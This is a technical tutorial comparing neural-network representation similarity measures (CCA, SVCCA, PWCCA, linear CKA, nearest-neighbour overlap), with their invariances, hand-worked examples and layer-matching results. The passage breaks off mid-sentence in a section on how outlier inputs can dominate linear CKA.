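# Comparing neural network representations with CCA, linear CKA and mutual nearest neighbours: what each score ignores and when it misleads

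## What it means for two representations to be the same

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron in the layer. The activations for n inputs form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. This table is the layer's representation of those inputs. To find out whether two networks have learned the same thing, researchers often take one table from each and compute a single similarity score.

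Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of the columns in one table that correlate with weighted sums of the columns in the other. Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures the similarity of every pair of inputs within each table, then compares the two sets of similarities. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both tables. These scores can rank the same pairs of networks in opposite orders, even on clean data, because each one ignores different changes to the activations.

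### Why not compare neuron by neuron

The order of the columns in each table is arbitrary, so matching the first column of one to the first column of the other, and so on, is not a reliable way to compare them. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that shuffling the units within a layer, and shuffling the outgoing weights to match, produces an equivalent network. There is no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same order.

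One option is to search for the order that best matches the units of one network to those of another. Li and colleagues tried this with four image classifiers that had the same design but different random starting weights, and that reached almost identical accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). They paired units across networks by how strongly their responses to the ImageNet validation images correlated. Some pairs had a correlation close to 1, but the worst-matched units in the first layer reached only about 0.3, even when several units could share a partner. One possible cause is that one network might use six units to represent a kind of variation, such as human faces, while another uses five, so one-to-one matching leaves a unit without a good partner. The networks did have subspaces in common, meaning the sets of patterns that weighted sums of a few units can produce, but they built them from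 different units.

Those were small networks by later standards, and language models match less well. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five training runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they took its best correlation with any neuron in another run and subtracted the best correlation after randomly rotating the other run's layers. In one medium-sized model, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) beat that baseline by more than 0.5, compared with 4.16% in the smaller model. The 0.5 cut-off is a matter of choice.

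Neuron matching does not improve with scale either. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's best match, across families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. The number of such pairs grew roughly as the neuron count to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so doubling the neurons multiplies the matches by about 1.4 to 1.6 and the matched share shrinks. They attribute this to superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it gives the most useful features a neuron each and mixes the rest in ways specific to that network. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that two models may hold the same features in different arrangements of neurons, which a neuron-level score would count as a difference.

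In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, part of the representation has no preferred coordinates. This part is the residual stream, a shared vector that carries information between blocks. *QuaRot* (2024) sketches a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues showing that, if the weights are adjusted to match, this vector can be rotated freely without changing the model's output, even though every number in the vector may change. If x is the stream as a column vector and a block computes W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinearity, then for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection) we can replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The block now receives Qx, and since QᵀQ = I, the rotation cancels before σ is applied. The block's output is rotated by Q, so it can be added to the rotated stream. RMSNorm, the normalisation step between blocks, divides the vector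 by a multiple of its length, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average over features, which singles out one direction, so this subtraction must first be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make a serious case that individual neurons matter more than all this suggests. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant carries one layer's activations onto the other's, from strong alignment, where single neurons match up to order and rescaling. They prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, provided the task makes real use of every neuron's nonlinearity. Intuitively, a common nonlinearity, the ReLU, puts a kink in the output wherever its neuron's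 input crosses zero, and no invertible linear map can remove a kink. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little on hard enough tasks. That may be true for networks with no neurons to spare. GPT-2 doesn't quite fit the theorem's setting, but match rates of a few per cent suggest that real language models are far from meeting its conditions.

### Two matrices with the same rows

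Let X be an n by p matrix and Y an n by q matrix, where row i of each holds the activations for the same input i. The widths p and q may differ, because even two transformers that compute the same function can have residual streams of different widths. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a way to widen the residual stream without changing the function the model computes. From here on, X and Y are centred, meaning that each column's mean has been subtracted so that every feature averages zero over the inputs.

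The covariance matrix records how features vary together across inputs:

C = XᵀX / n.

It is p by p, with variances on the diagonal. (Some people divide by n − 1, which makes no difference to any of the three scores.) The Gram matrix instead records how inputs resemble one another across features:

K = XXᵀ.

The Gram matrix of a representation is n by n, and its entry (i, j) is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j. Its size does not depend on the number of neurons, so the Gram matrices of X and Y can be compared directly even when p and q differ.

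The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

X = USVᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular unit-length patterns over the inputs, the columns of V are perpendicular unit-length directions in feature space, and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which are the strengths of the patterns. Substitution gives C = V(S²/n)Vᵀ and K = US²Uᵀ. The Gram matrix K therefore depends only on U and S, and not on V, which determines how the patterns are spread over particular neurons.

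Whitening is a linear transformation that leaves the features uncorrelated and with variance 1. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, give the condition on the whitening matrix W. For data stored in rows it reads

Z = XWᵀ, with WᵀW = C⁻¹.

Whitening needs an invertible covariance matrix, and hence more inputs than features. It is stronger than standardising, which divides each feature by its own standard deviation and leaves the correlations in place. Any W = QC^(−1/2) with Q orthogonal satisfies the condition, and ZCA, PCA and Cholesky whitening are different choices of Q. In terms of the decomposition above, every whitened version of X is √n U followed by some rotation. Whitening therefore keeps the patterns over inputs but discards their relative strengths, which is why whitening first can change a score a great deal.

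### Invariance and the families of transformations

A score is invariant to a transformation if applying it to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, state this for whole families: s is invariant to a family when s(X, Y) = s(f(X), g(Y)) for all X and Y and for every f and g in it. The two transformations need not be the same, so each network can have a rotation of its own. Such a score cannot tell X from f(X). Three of the families sit one inside the next:

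- Permutation, X → XP, reorders the columns.
- Orthogonal transformation, X → XQ with QᵀQ = I, rotates or reflects the feature space. It leaves the Gram matrix exactly as it was, since XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and with it every distance and angle between inputs.
- Invertible linear transformation, X → XA with A any invertible matrix, may also stretch some directions and shrink others. Distances and angles generally change.

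Every permutation is orthogonal, and every orthogonal transformation is linear and invertible, so a score that is invariant to one of these families is also invariant to the smaller ones inside it. Isotropic scaling, X → cX with c > 0, is linear and invertible but is orthogonal only when c = 1. It multiplies all distances by c and preserves angles. Translation adds the same vector to every row, which preserves distances but changes angles measured from the origin. Translation is not linear. Translations and invertible linear maps together generate the affine transformations.

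Researchers disagree about which transformations should count as "no change". *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) treats groups of neurons that differ by an affine map as essentially the same, because the next layer begins with an affine map anyway. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues would count only rotation and isotropic scaling.

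A compromise looks tempting here. Rotating the features seems harmless, and so does changing the units of each one separately, so why not ask for a score that disregards both and still registers general linear distortion? No such score exists, as Kornblith and colleagues observe. Take any invertible matrix A and write its singular value decomposition as A = LDRᵀ, with L and R orthogonal and D diagonal. The entries of D are all positive because A is invertible. Then

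XA = ((XL)D)Rᵀ.

Multiplying X by an invertible matrix A is equivalent to a rotation, then a rescaling of each feature by its own positive number, then another rotation. If neither rotation nor rescaling individual features changes the score, then s(XA, Y) = s(X, Y) for every invertible A, and the same argument works for Y. This includes even a shear that adds the first feature to the second, which is a rotation, then a stretch by 1.618 and 0.618 along the two axes, then another rotation. A score that is sensitive to stretching therefore cannot be invariant to both rotation and the rescaling of individual features.

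### Two pairs to compute by hand

Four inputs are enough to pull the scores apart. Take three features:

a = (1, 1, −1, −1)
b = (1, −1, 1, −1)
c = (1, −1, −1, 1)

The features a, b and c each have mean zero and variance 1, and any two of them are uncorrelated. Every centred feature on four inputs is a weighted sum of these three.

Pair A is X = [3a, b] and Y = [a, 3b]. The four rows of X are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the corners of a rectangle 6 wide and 2 high. The rows of Y are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 6 high. Each input is at the same corner in both rectangles, but the distances between inputs differ. Input 1 is 2 units from input 2 and 6 from input 3 in X, and 6 units from input 2 and 2 from input 3 in Y. Rotations preserve distances, so no rotation turns X into Y. Rotating Y by a right angle gives a rectangle with the same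 outline as X, but with the wrong inputs at the corners. A linear map can turn X into Y by dividing the first feature by 3 and multiplying the second by 3, so the two representations hold the same information and differ only in how each feature is scaled.

Pair B is X = [10a, b] and Y = [10a, c]. The rows of X are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Y has the same rows, except that the last two, for inputs 3 and 4, are swapped. In both plots, inputs 1 and 2 form a cluster on the right and inputs 3 and 4 form one on the left. The clusters are 20 units apart, and the two points in each are 2 units apart. No distance between two inputs changes by more than about 0.1 from X to Y, and the large feature, 10a, which accounts for 100/101 of the variance, is identical. Yet no linear map turns X into Y, because c is uncorrelated with both a and b. A nonlinear function could recover c from X,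 because c is the entrywise product of a and b.

An invertible linear map turns one representation in Pair A into the other, but their distances are very different. The representations in Pair B have nearly the same distances, but no linear map turns one into the other.

The table shows how each family affects the three scores. Its entries for CCA and linear CKA agree with the tabulations by Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues. For neighbour overlap, Klabunde and colleagues list a close relative of mKNN that divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two neighbour sets. Any neighbour-overlap score depends on how closeness is measured. Translating all the points leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes cosine similarity, the usual default, because it measures angles from the origin. Centring the activations first removes this dependence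 on translation.

| Transformation of the features | CCA | Linear CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Orthogonal transformation | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Isotropic scaling | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Separate rescaling of each feature | Invariant | Not invariant | Not invariant |
| Any invertible linear transformation | Invariant | Not invariant | Not invariant |
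| Translation | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant with Euclidean distance or after centring; not with cosine similarity on raw activations |

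## Canonical correlation analysis: comparing the subspaces that features span

CCA measures only how closely the spans of two representations line up, where a representation's span is the subspace of all weighted sums of its columns. Harold Hotelling introduced the method in 1936, and *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to comparing deep networks.

### From a search to a formula

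Take one weighted sum of the columns of X, written Xw, and one of the columns of Y, written Yv. Each is a list of n numbers, one per input. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of weights can reach:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv) over all w and v.

The second canonical correlation, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between a new Xw that is uncorrelated with the first Xw and a new Yv that is uncorrelated with the first Yv. The search continues in this way until the narrower representation has no directions left, so if X is the narrower one and has p independent columns, there are p canonical correlations. All lie between 0 and 1, because flipping the sign of w turns a negative correlation into a positive one.

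Nobody has to run this search. Choose a matrix Q_X whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same subspace as the columns of X. Then X = Q_X R_X for some invertible matrix R_X, and likewise Y = Q_Y R_Y. (The matrix U from the singular value decomposition will do for Q_X. Up to a factor of √n, Q_X is a whitened X.) Now put u = R_X w and t = R_Y v, so that Xw = Q_X u and Yv = Q_Y t. The columns are centred, so the correlation is just the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

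corr(Xw, Yv) = uᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)t / (‖u‖ ‖t‖).

The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of the matrix Q_XᵀQ_Y. The next Xw must be uncorrelated with the first, so the next u must be perpendicular to the first, and the largest value left is the second singular value. The canonical correlations are therefore the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces.

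Two summaries are in common use:

mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p) / p

mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²) / p = ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖² / p,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries, so the second summary doesn't even need the singular values. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the first sum but only 0.09 to the second, which therefore gives weak correlations much less credit. As Kornblith and colleagues show, the mean squared correlation is also the share of the variance in Q_X that a linear regression on Y explains.

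Both summaries divide by the smaller width, so a score of 1 means only that the narrower span lies inside the wider one. Raghu and colleagues give an example with a 50-dimensional representation and two 200-dimensional ones. Both wider representations contain all 50 directions of the first, but their other 150 directions are noise in one and useful features in the other. CCA gives the same result when either is compared with the 50-dimensional representation.

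CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformations of either representation. If A is invertible, XA has the same column span as X, so any orthonormal basis for XA is Q_X B for some orthogonal B. The matrix in the formula becomes BᵀQ_XᵀQ_Y, which has the same singular values as Q_XᵀQ_Y because B is orthogonal. The same argument works for Y. Centring removes any translation first, so CCA is also invariant to invertible affine transformations.

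In the two worked pairs, a, b and c each have length 2, so a/2, b/2 and c/2 have length 1. In Pair A, X = [3a, b] and Y = [a, 3b] both have the basis [a/2, b/2]. Q_XᵀQ_Y is therefore the identity matrix, both correlations are 1, and **Pair A scores 1**. In Pair B, X = [10a, b] has the basis [a/2, b/2] and Y = [10a, c] has the basis [a/2, c/2]. The correlations are 1 and 0, so **Pair B scores 0.5** on either summary. CCA scores Pair A higher even though the distances in X and Y are almost identical in Pair B and disagree badly in Pair A.

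### When there are as many features as inputs

No score that is invariant to every invertible linear map can distinguish between representations that each have as many independent features as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved this in 2019. They showed that if X and Y are n by p matrices of rank n, where n is the number of inputs, and s is any score that is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

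To see why, suppose the n rows of X are independent vectors in p dimensions. We can add p − n rows to complete a basis, which gives a square invertible matrix X′. We do the same for Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and X′A = Y′. The top n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so invariance gives s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

With enough dimensions, a linear map can move n linearly independent points to any other n linearly independent positions. X and Y would therefore get the same score against Z even if X came from a trained network and Y from a random number generator.

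Once every column is centred to sum to zero, the last row equals minus the sum of the others, so the rank is at most n − 1 and the theorem as stated never applies. The same problem still arises, but with n − 1 independent features instead of n. If X and Y are centred and have rank n − 1, their first n − 1 rows are independent. By the argument above, some A maps those rows of X to those of Y, and it therefore also maps the last row of X to the last row of Y. For CCA the common value is 1, because n − 1 independent centred features span every centred pattern, so with four inputs [a, b, c] scores 1 against any other representation.

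The score is inflated well before that point. Two subspaces of dimensions p and q inside a space of n dimensions must share at least p + q − n dimensions. *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023) points out that this many canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the data. Centring leaves n − 1 dimensions, so the number becomes p + q − n + 1. For two layers of 768 independent features on 1,000 inputs, 537 of the 768 correlations are exactly 1, so the score cannot fall below about 0.70. The same happens in pair B, where centring the four inputs leaves three dimensions. Two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line, so the score would be at least 0.5 even if the two representations did not have the feature a in common.

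With more than p + q inputs, no correlations are forced to equal 1, but CCA still overestimates them. Bykhovskaya and Gorin analyse the case of one true correlation among many unrelated directions. With 1,000 features in one representation, 1,500 in the other, 8,000 inputs and a true squared correlation of 0.49, their formula gives about 0.66 for the largest squared correlation in the sample.

This matters most for convolutional networks, which process images and have a copy of each feature at every position. A layer with 64 features at each of 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 neurons, more than the number of images in many training sets. When comparing the same layer across networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each position as a separate input, which gives 64 columns in total and 1,024 rows for each image. Positions in different layers need not correspond, so for those comparisons they use one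 column per neuron, which again leaves too few inputs.

### Every direction counts the same

Even with plenty of inputs, CCA has a second weakness. Let u₁, u₂, … be the columns of U in the singular value decomposition of X, and z₁, z₂, … the corresponding columns for Y. The mean squared correlation is then

(1/p) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢᵀzⱼ)²,

a form that Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, also use. The singular values do not appear, so a pattern's strength makes no difference. Replace the 10 in Pair B by 1,000. The feature b now holds about a millionth of the variance of X, and the score is still 0.5.

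Weak directions are also the easiest to disturb. If X = [1000a, b], adding c to the second column changes the matrix by only 0.1% of its size, which could be a small measurement error. Yet the second canonical correlation between the old and new matrices is only 0.71, which brings the mean correlation down to 0.85 and the mean squared correlation to 0.75.

Real layers seem to have many directions that contribute little. In a 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, Raghu and colleagues projected a layer of 512 neurons onto the 25 directions that best matched a second training run, and the network kept nearly all its accuracy. If two such layers matched perfectly on those 25 directions and had nothing else in common, their CCA score would be 25/512, or about 0.05.

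Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found something similar over the course of training. They compared a layer partway through training with the same layer at the end, in image classifiers and small recurrent language models. Many of the canonical correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off. Directions that stabilised early remained stable, while the least stable ones kept changing, and they concluded that these were probably noise. That is reasonable, though a direction can change during training and still carry information.

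### SVCCA: drop the weak directions first

In singular vector CCA (SVCCA), Raghu and colleagues first compute the singular value decomposition of each representation and keep only the strongest directions, enough to explain 99% of the variance. They then run CCA on these directions and report the mean correlation.

In Pair B, the feature 10a holds 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA drops b and c, compares 10a with itself, and gives 1 instead of 0.5. But the appendix of the same paper defines the cut-off using the singular values rather than their squares. The feature 10a then accounts for only 10/11 of the total, so SVCCA keeps b and c and gives 0.5.

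The method is no longer invariant to general linear maps. Rotation or isotropic scaling doesn't change U or the relative sizes of the singular values, so the method keeps the same directions, but stretching one feature can change which directions it keeps. In pair A, a 99% threshold keeps both features and the score is 1. A 70% threshold keeps only 3a from X and only 3b from Y. These are uncorrelated, so the score falls to 0, even though an invertible linear map turns X into Y. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) mentions 70% as a typical rule of thumb.

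SVCCA rests on the assumption that the directions with the most variance are the ones worth comparing. Song and colleagues explain why this can fail: the directions with the most variance in one dataset need not be the ones that correlate with the other. They simulated 30 samples of two 20-dimensional datasets with three shared signals of variance 1.5 and, in each dataset, two private signals of variance 5. Keeping five components worked best, because that was enough to include the shared signals as well as the stronger private ones. Keeping fewer made the correlations too low, and keeping more made them too high. With real networks nobody knows the right number in advance, and in 2019 Kornblith and colleagues found no threshold at which SVCCA revealed the layer structure of a small convolutional network.

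Researchers still use SVCCA on language models, but the name refers to several calculations. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses the official code, which discards directions below 10⁻¹⁰ and averages the correlations up to a default threshold of 0.98. Kang and colleagues keep the top ten components of each representation and average the squared correlations. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations, which grows without limit as any correlation approaches 1. SVCCA values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

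### Projection-weighted CCA: keep every direction but weight it

Morcos and colleagues proposed a repair with no cut-off. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical pattern in X, that is, the weighted sum Xw that achieves ρᵢ, scaled to length 1. Let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is the weighted mean

Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢᵀxⱼ|.

A pattern gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the neurons' activity. In Pair A every correlation is 1, so the weights make no difference and PWCCA is 1. In Pair B the patterns are a/2 and b/2, with weights 20 and 2, so PWCCA is 20/22, or 0.91.

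Morcos and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of artificial 200-neuron representations in which some dimensions carried a common signal and the rest carried independent noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean dropped steeply, SVCCA dropped less, and PWCCA hardly changed. They had made the noise weaker than the signal, and justified this by noting that networks tolerate the removal of small weights. The test therefore shows that PWCCA works when weak directions are noise, but not whether weak directions in real networks are noise.

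PWCCA is invariant to fewer transformations than SVCCA. Stretching features changes its weights, so changing X in Pair B from [10a, b] to [a, 10b] lowers PWCCA from 0.91 to 0.09. Even a rotation can change the weights, because a sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes. For X = [3a, b] and Y = [a + b, c], the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, the weights are equal, and PWCCA is 0.5. Rotating X to [(9a + b)/√10, (3b − 3a)/√10] preserves all distances between inputs but lowers PWCCA to 0.42. Reordering the neurons doesn't change PWCCA, because each weight is a sum over all of them, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as lacking permutation invariance.

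These losses affect only the representation that supplies the weights. An invertible linear map of Y doesn't change its span, so every hᵢ and ρᵢ stays the same. But taking the weights from one representation makes PWCCA asymmetric. For X = [10a, b] and Y = [a, c], the score is 0.91 with weights from X and 0.5 with weights from Y.

Squaring both the correlations and the inner products in the weights fixes the rotation problem. Kornblith and colleagues show that the result is exactly the share of the variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains, which is 100/101 for Pair B. This score is still asymmetric and still sensitive to stretching X.

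*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) finds no consensus on which CCA variant to prefer, and settles on PWCCA because it needs no additional hyperparameters (settings that the researcher must pick). The researcher must still choose which representation supplies the weights. Kornblith and colleagues avoided this choice by computing PWCCA in both directions and adding the results.

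## Linear CKA: comparing the similarities between inputs

Linear CKA compares two representations through their Gram matrices, which contain the similarity between each pair of inputs. These similarities depend on how strong each pattern over the inputs is, so linear CKA is sensitive to the stretching and shrinking of features that CCA ignores. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019, but statisticians have known it as the RV coefficient since 1976. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* lists it among the most widely used scores for comparing networks.

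### From pairs of inputs to pairs of features

Take the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The total is large when the pairs of inputs with large inner products in X also have large inner products in Y. The same total can be computed from the features:

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖².

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it stays the same when the last factor of a product moves to the front. The final step holds because tr(MMᵀ) is the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX is n times the covariance between a feature of Y and a feature of X, so comparing how two networks arrange the inputs is equivalent to adding up the squared covariances between all their features. We can therefore use whichever matrices are smaller, the n by n ones or the ones whose size depends on the layer widths.

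This total depends on units, since doubling every activation in X multiplies it by four. Dividing by the sizes of the two Gram matrices removes the dependence:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Setting Y = X in the identity above gives ‖XᵀX‖ = ‖XXᵀ‖, so linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each treated as a list of n² numbers. It can't be negative, because the numerator is a sum of squares. It is 0 when every feature of X is uncorrelated with every feature of Y. It is 1 when one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, which happens only if a rotation or reflection and an isotropic scaling turn X into Y (with columns of zeros added to the narrower one if the widths differ). CCA gives 1 in more cases than this. For example, when X = [a] and Y = [a, b], CCA gives 1 and linear CKA gives 0.71.

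Linear CKA is invariant to orthogonal transformations because they leave the Gram matrix unchanged. It is also invariant to isotropic scaling. If c is a positive number, the Gram matrix of cX is c²K, and the factor c² cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Both arguments apply separately to Y.

Multiplying X by a general invertible matrix A changes the Gram matrix to XAAᵀXᵀ. AAᵀ doesn't cancel, so the score can change, as it does in Pair A. In X = [3a, b], input 1 has inner products 10, 8, −8 and −10 with inputs 1 to 4. In Y = [a, 3b], they are 10, −8, 8 and −10. The products add up to 100 − 64 − 64 + 100 = 72, and the other three inputs give the same total, so the numerator is 288. The squared entries of either Gram matrix add up to 1,312, so **Pair A scores 288/1312, or about 0.22**, even though an invertible linear map turns X into Y. In Pair B, with X = [10a, b] and Y = [10a,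 c], only the two copies of 10a covary between X and Y. **Pair B scores 160000/160016, or about 0.9999**, although b and c are unrelated. CCA ranked the pairs in the opposite order, with scores of 1 for Pair A and 0.5 for Pair B.

### Overlaps weighted by variance

The singular value decomposition explains the reversal. As before, let u₁, u₂, … be the unit-length patterns over the inputs that make up X, and z₁, z₂, … those that make up Y. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the squared singular values that go with them, which are n times the variance along each principal direction. Then

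CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀzⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The mean squared CCA correlation adds up the same overlaps (uᵢᵀzⱼ)² with equal weight, while linear CKA weights each one by the product of the two variances. In Pair A the patterns match perfectly, but a has variance 36 in X and only 4 in Y, and b has the reverse. The numerator is therefore 36 × 4 + 4 × 36 = 288, whereas matching variances would have given 36² + 4² = 1,312. In Pair B the shared pattern contributes 400 × 400. The patterns b and c don't overlap, but even a perfect match between them would have added only 4 × 4.

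Because the weights are products, weak components lose their influence quickly. If the 10 in Pair B is replaced by a number s, the score becomes s⁴/(s⁴ + 1). At s = 2, the unrelated features hold a fifth of the variance in each representation, but the score is still 0.94. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of the same failure in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. They shuffle the points within one of two distant clusters, which destroys the arrangement inside that cluster. As the clusters move further apart, CKA between the original and the shuffled version approaches 1.

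Kornblith and colleagues wanted large components to count for more than small ones. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, so a component's scale affects training. In their 2019 experiments, networks trained from different random starting weights also developed similar large components, which mostly determine the distances between inputs. A score that ignores scale can't distinguish a pair of networks that agree only on their largest components from a pair that agree only on their smallest.

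But a network's features can change scale without changing what the network computes. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias triple, its output triples too, and dividing its outgoing weights by three cancels the effect. So, after centring, [3a, b] and [a, 3b] could be the same layer in two networks that compute the same function. With s in place of 3, their linear CKA is 2s²/(s⁴ + 1), which falls towards 0 as s grows. Copying a neuron has a similar effect, because nine copies of a contribute as much to the Gram matrix as a single 3a. Yamins and Nayebi prove that an exact linear match between two layers doesn't guarantee a high linear CKA, and they remove the effects of rescaling and copying before computing their own version of the score.

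Canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, moves continuously between the two weightings. Kornblith and colleagues show that it replaces each weight λᵢ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where the researcher chooses the number κ. With κ = 0 every weight is 1, which gives CCA (apart from a constant factor if the widths differ). As κ grows, the weights become proportional to λᵢ, and with suitable normalisation the result approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advise against using canonical ridge for exploratory work because there is no obvious way to choose κ.

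CKA also works with measures of similarity other than the inner product. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. With a small bandwidth σ, only close neighbours count as similar. Researchers usually set σ to a fraction of the median distance. The bandwidth then scales with the data, which makes the score invariant to isotropic scaling, as *REEF* (2024) proves. At large bandwidths the kernel is roughly 1 − d²/2σ². Centring removes the constant and turns −d²/2 into the centred inner product, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) bounds the difference by a constant times (r/σ)², where σ is in units of the median distance and r is the ratio of the largest distance to the median. The bound holds when σ is at least r/2.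 *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) points out that an RBF kernel with a badly tuned bandwidth may therefore share the weaknesses of the linear one. The choice of kernel doesn't always matter much. Across 64 vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that RBF CKA with σ at 0.2 correlated highly with linear CKA.

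### The layer-matching test

The main evidence for linear CKA in 2019 was a test on several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The test was to use the score to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another. A sensible score should be highest for the layer at the same depth.

Kornblith and colleagues ran this test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best of the CCA variants 15.1%. Guessing among the nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time. Normalisation was essential, since the numerator of CKA alone scored only 22.2%. RBF CKA matched the linear version at a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance, but dropped to 80.6% at 0.2 times.

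They also tried ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, and every score did far better than chance. The table gives the range over the four places in a sublayer where they recorded activations. Its last column comes from *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which repeated the test on two sizes of GPT-2, with five training runs of each.

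| Score | Convolutional networks, 2019 | Transformer encoders, 2019 | GPT-2 small / medium, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% | 69% / 61% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% | 16% / 7% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% | not tested |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation in 2019) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% | 50% / 44% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% | not tested |

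On the Transformers, plain CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places, probably because it had enough data. The translation test used 75,804 tokens, and all the layers had the same width. In the convolutional networks, the widest layers had 16,384 neurons against 50,000 training images. Having so few images per neuron inflates canonical correlations, most of all for the widest layers. So the gap between 99.3% and 15.1% is better evidence of how CCA performs with too few inputs than of which invariance is right.

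In the Transformers, one operation in each sublayer multiplies every feature by its own constant. After this step, linear CKA scored attention sublayers as more similar to each other than to the feed-forward sublayers between them. CCA can't detect the effect of this step because its scores are the same before and after it.

Later results are mixed. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) confirmed that linear CKA matches layers very well across networks and that PWCCA struggles, but every method had trouble with vision transformers. On GPT-2, linear CKA beat SVCCA but lost to two methods that describe each activation by its relation to a set of reference activations. The better of the two, the ITDA paper's own method, reached 88% and 89%. The layer-matching test is still a common baseline, and *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) uses it on ten convolutional networks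 of the original design. Passing the test shows that a score can rank layers, but not what a value such as 0.6 means. Linear CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs and many features, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe stress in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

### A few inputs can control the score

One input that is far from all the others creates a high-variance direction by itself, and linear CKA gives that direction a large weight.

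Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and X has 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1. Y has 100 other features of variance 1, which are uncorrelated with each other and with everything in X. Linear CKA is 0, and a typical input is about 10 units from the mean. Now pick an input that happens to be exactly at the mean in both representations, and give X and Y one extra feature each that puts this input d units away from all the others. The extra feature has a squared singular value of about d², and the original ones have 1,000 each, so

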